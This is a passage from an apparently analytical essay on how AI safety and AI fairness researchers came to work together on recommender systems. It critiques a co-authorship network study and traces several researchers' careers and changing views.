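The platforms' offers do not seem to have been the main attraction. Milli continued to study Twitter after leaving the company, using a browser extension and funding from CHAI, and CHAI's simulations had never needed a platform's data. Jobs at technology companies were also available to people who studied other things. Of the nine former doctoral students on Hardt's page, four are at Meta, Anthropic or OpenAI, including John Miller, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Milli and Dragan.

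Proximity therefore best explains who wrote together, and the problem of proxies best explains what they wrote about. But every explanation here was fitted after the fact to the careers of about a dozen people.

### Co-authorship across the two fields

These projects were exceptions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write together. They started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT and the largest machine learning meetings. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Only 9.5% of the papers contained keywords from both lists.

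For the main analysis, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and looked at who had written with whom:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Collaborations within one field | 83.1% |
| Safety researchers' collaborations that were with other safety researchers | 73.5% |
| Ethics researchers' collaborations that were with other ethics researchers | 68.2% |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps of co-authorship | 16.9% |
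| The same, after shuffling the field labels at random | 21.5% |

The first three figures imply that for each collaboration between the two fields, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. If the same people had paired up regardless of field, about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within one field, well below the observed 83.1%.

However, those three figures are consistent only if everyone counted had a single label, "safety" or "ethics", and 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists. The calculation must either leave these people out or assign each of them to a side, and they are the people most likely to connect the fields. A fairness researcher could be counted as a mixed author just for using "Goodhart's law", which is on the safety list, in one abstract. The lists themselves also blur the boundary, because Roytburg and Miller drew some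 of their ethics keywords from an article co-written by Russell and Nitzberg of CHAI.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how much the links between the fields depend on a few authors. The best-connected 1% lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, and the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how scientists generally collaborate, with a few prolific people linking many others. The 16.9% in the table is better evidence of a divide between these fields, though the gap is modest.

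The study can't show whether feeds brought the fields closer together. It reports on the fields as a whole, and several of the main recommender projects fall outside its 12 conferences. The synthesis appeared in a journal on recommender systems, for example, and the Twitter audit in *PNAS Nexus*. Comparing joint projects on feeds with an average for all of AI would also be unfair, since those projects would be chosen for their mixed authorship. A proper comparison would measure the share of all recommender papers that have authors from both fields, and the same share for another subject such as image classification.

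### A shared topic, shared papers and changed minds

Safety and fairness researchers came to share a topic, but they could have done so without noticing each other. Vendrov and Nixon wrote in 2019 that they knew of no non-profit working on the technical problem of aligning recommenders. Fairness researchers had already held workshops on responsible recommendation in Como in 2017 and Vancouver in 2018, according to FAccTRec (2021), a later meeting in the same series that Ekstrand helped to organise.

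Researchers from both groups also wrote together, but few did, and seldom for long. After the synthesis, the people who had met while working on it mostly moved on to separate subjects. By 2023, according to dblp, Andrus was publishing on labour and political economy. Hadfield-Menell now lists the internals of AI systems and learning from human feedback among his group's subjects. Milli, at Meta, and Stray, at CHAI, kept working on disagreement between people.

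Evidence that anyone changed their views is much weaker. Stray is the most likely case. In 2020 he distinguished his work on "narrow alignment" from the problem of artificial general intelligence. On his page, he now warns that AI systems could inflame human conflict until people destroy each other, and calls this "a catastrophic AI risk". He adopted this safety-research language after several years at a safety centre. But his subject is still conflict between people, which he also knew from peacebuilding, and AI changed enormously in those years.

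Hadfield-Menell's views seem to have changed less. As a doctoral student, he already wanted algorithms to pursue the goals of "their users, designers, and society in general". The paper on values engineering he wrote with Stray and colleagues defines recommender alignment in almost the same words. On this point, he brought his idea of alignment to the collaboration.

None of the six says in these papers and profiles that the other field changed their mind about future AI or present discrimination. People rarely mention this in a professional biography, so interviews would be a better way to find out.
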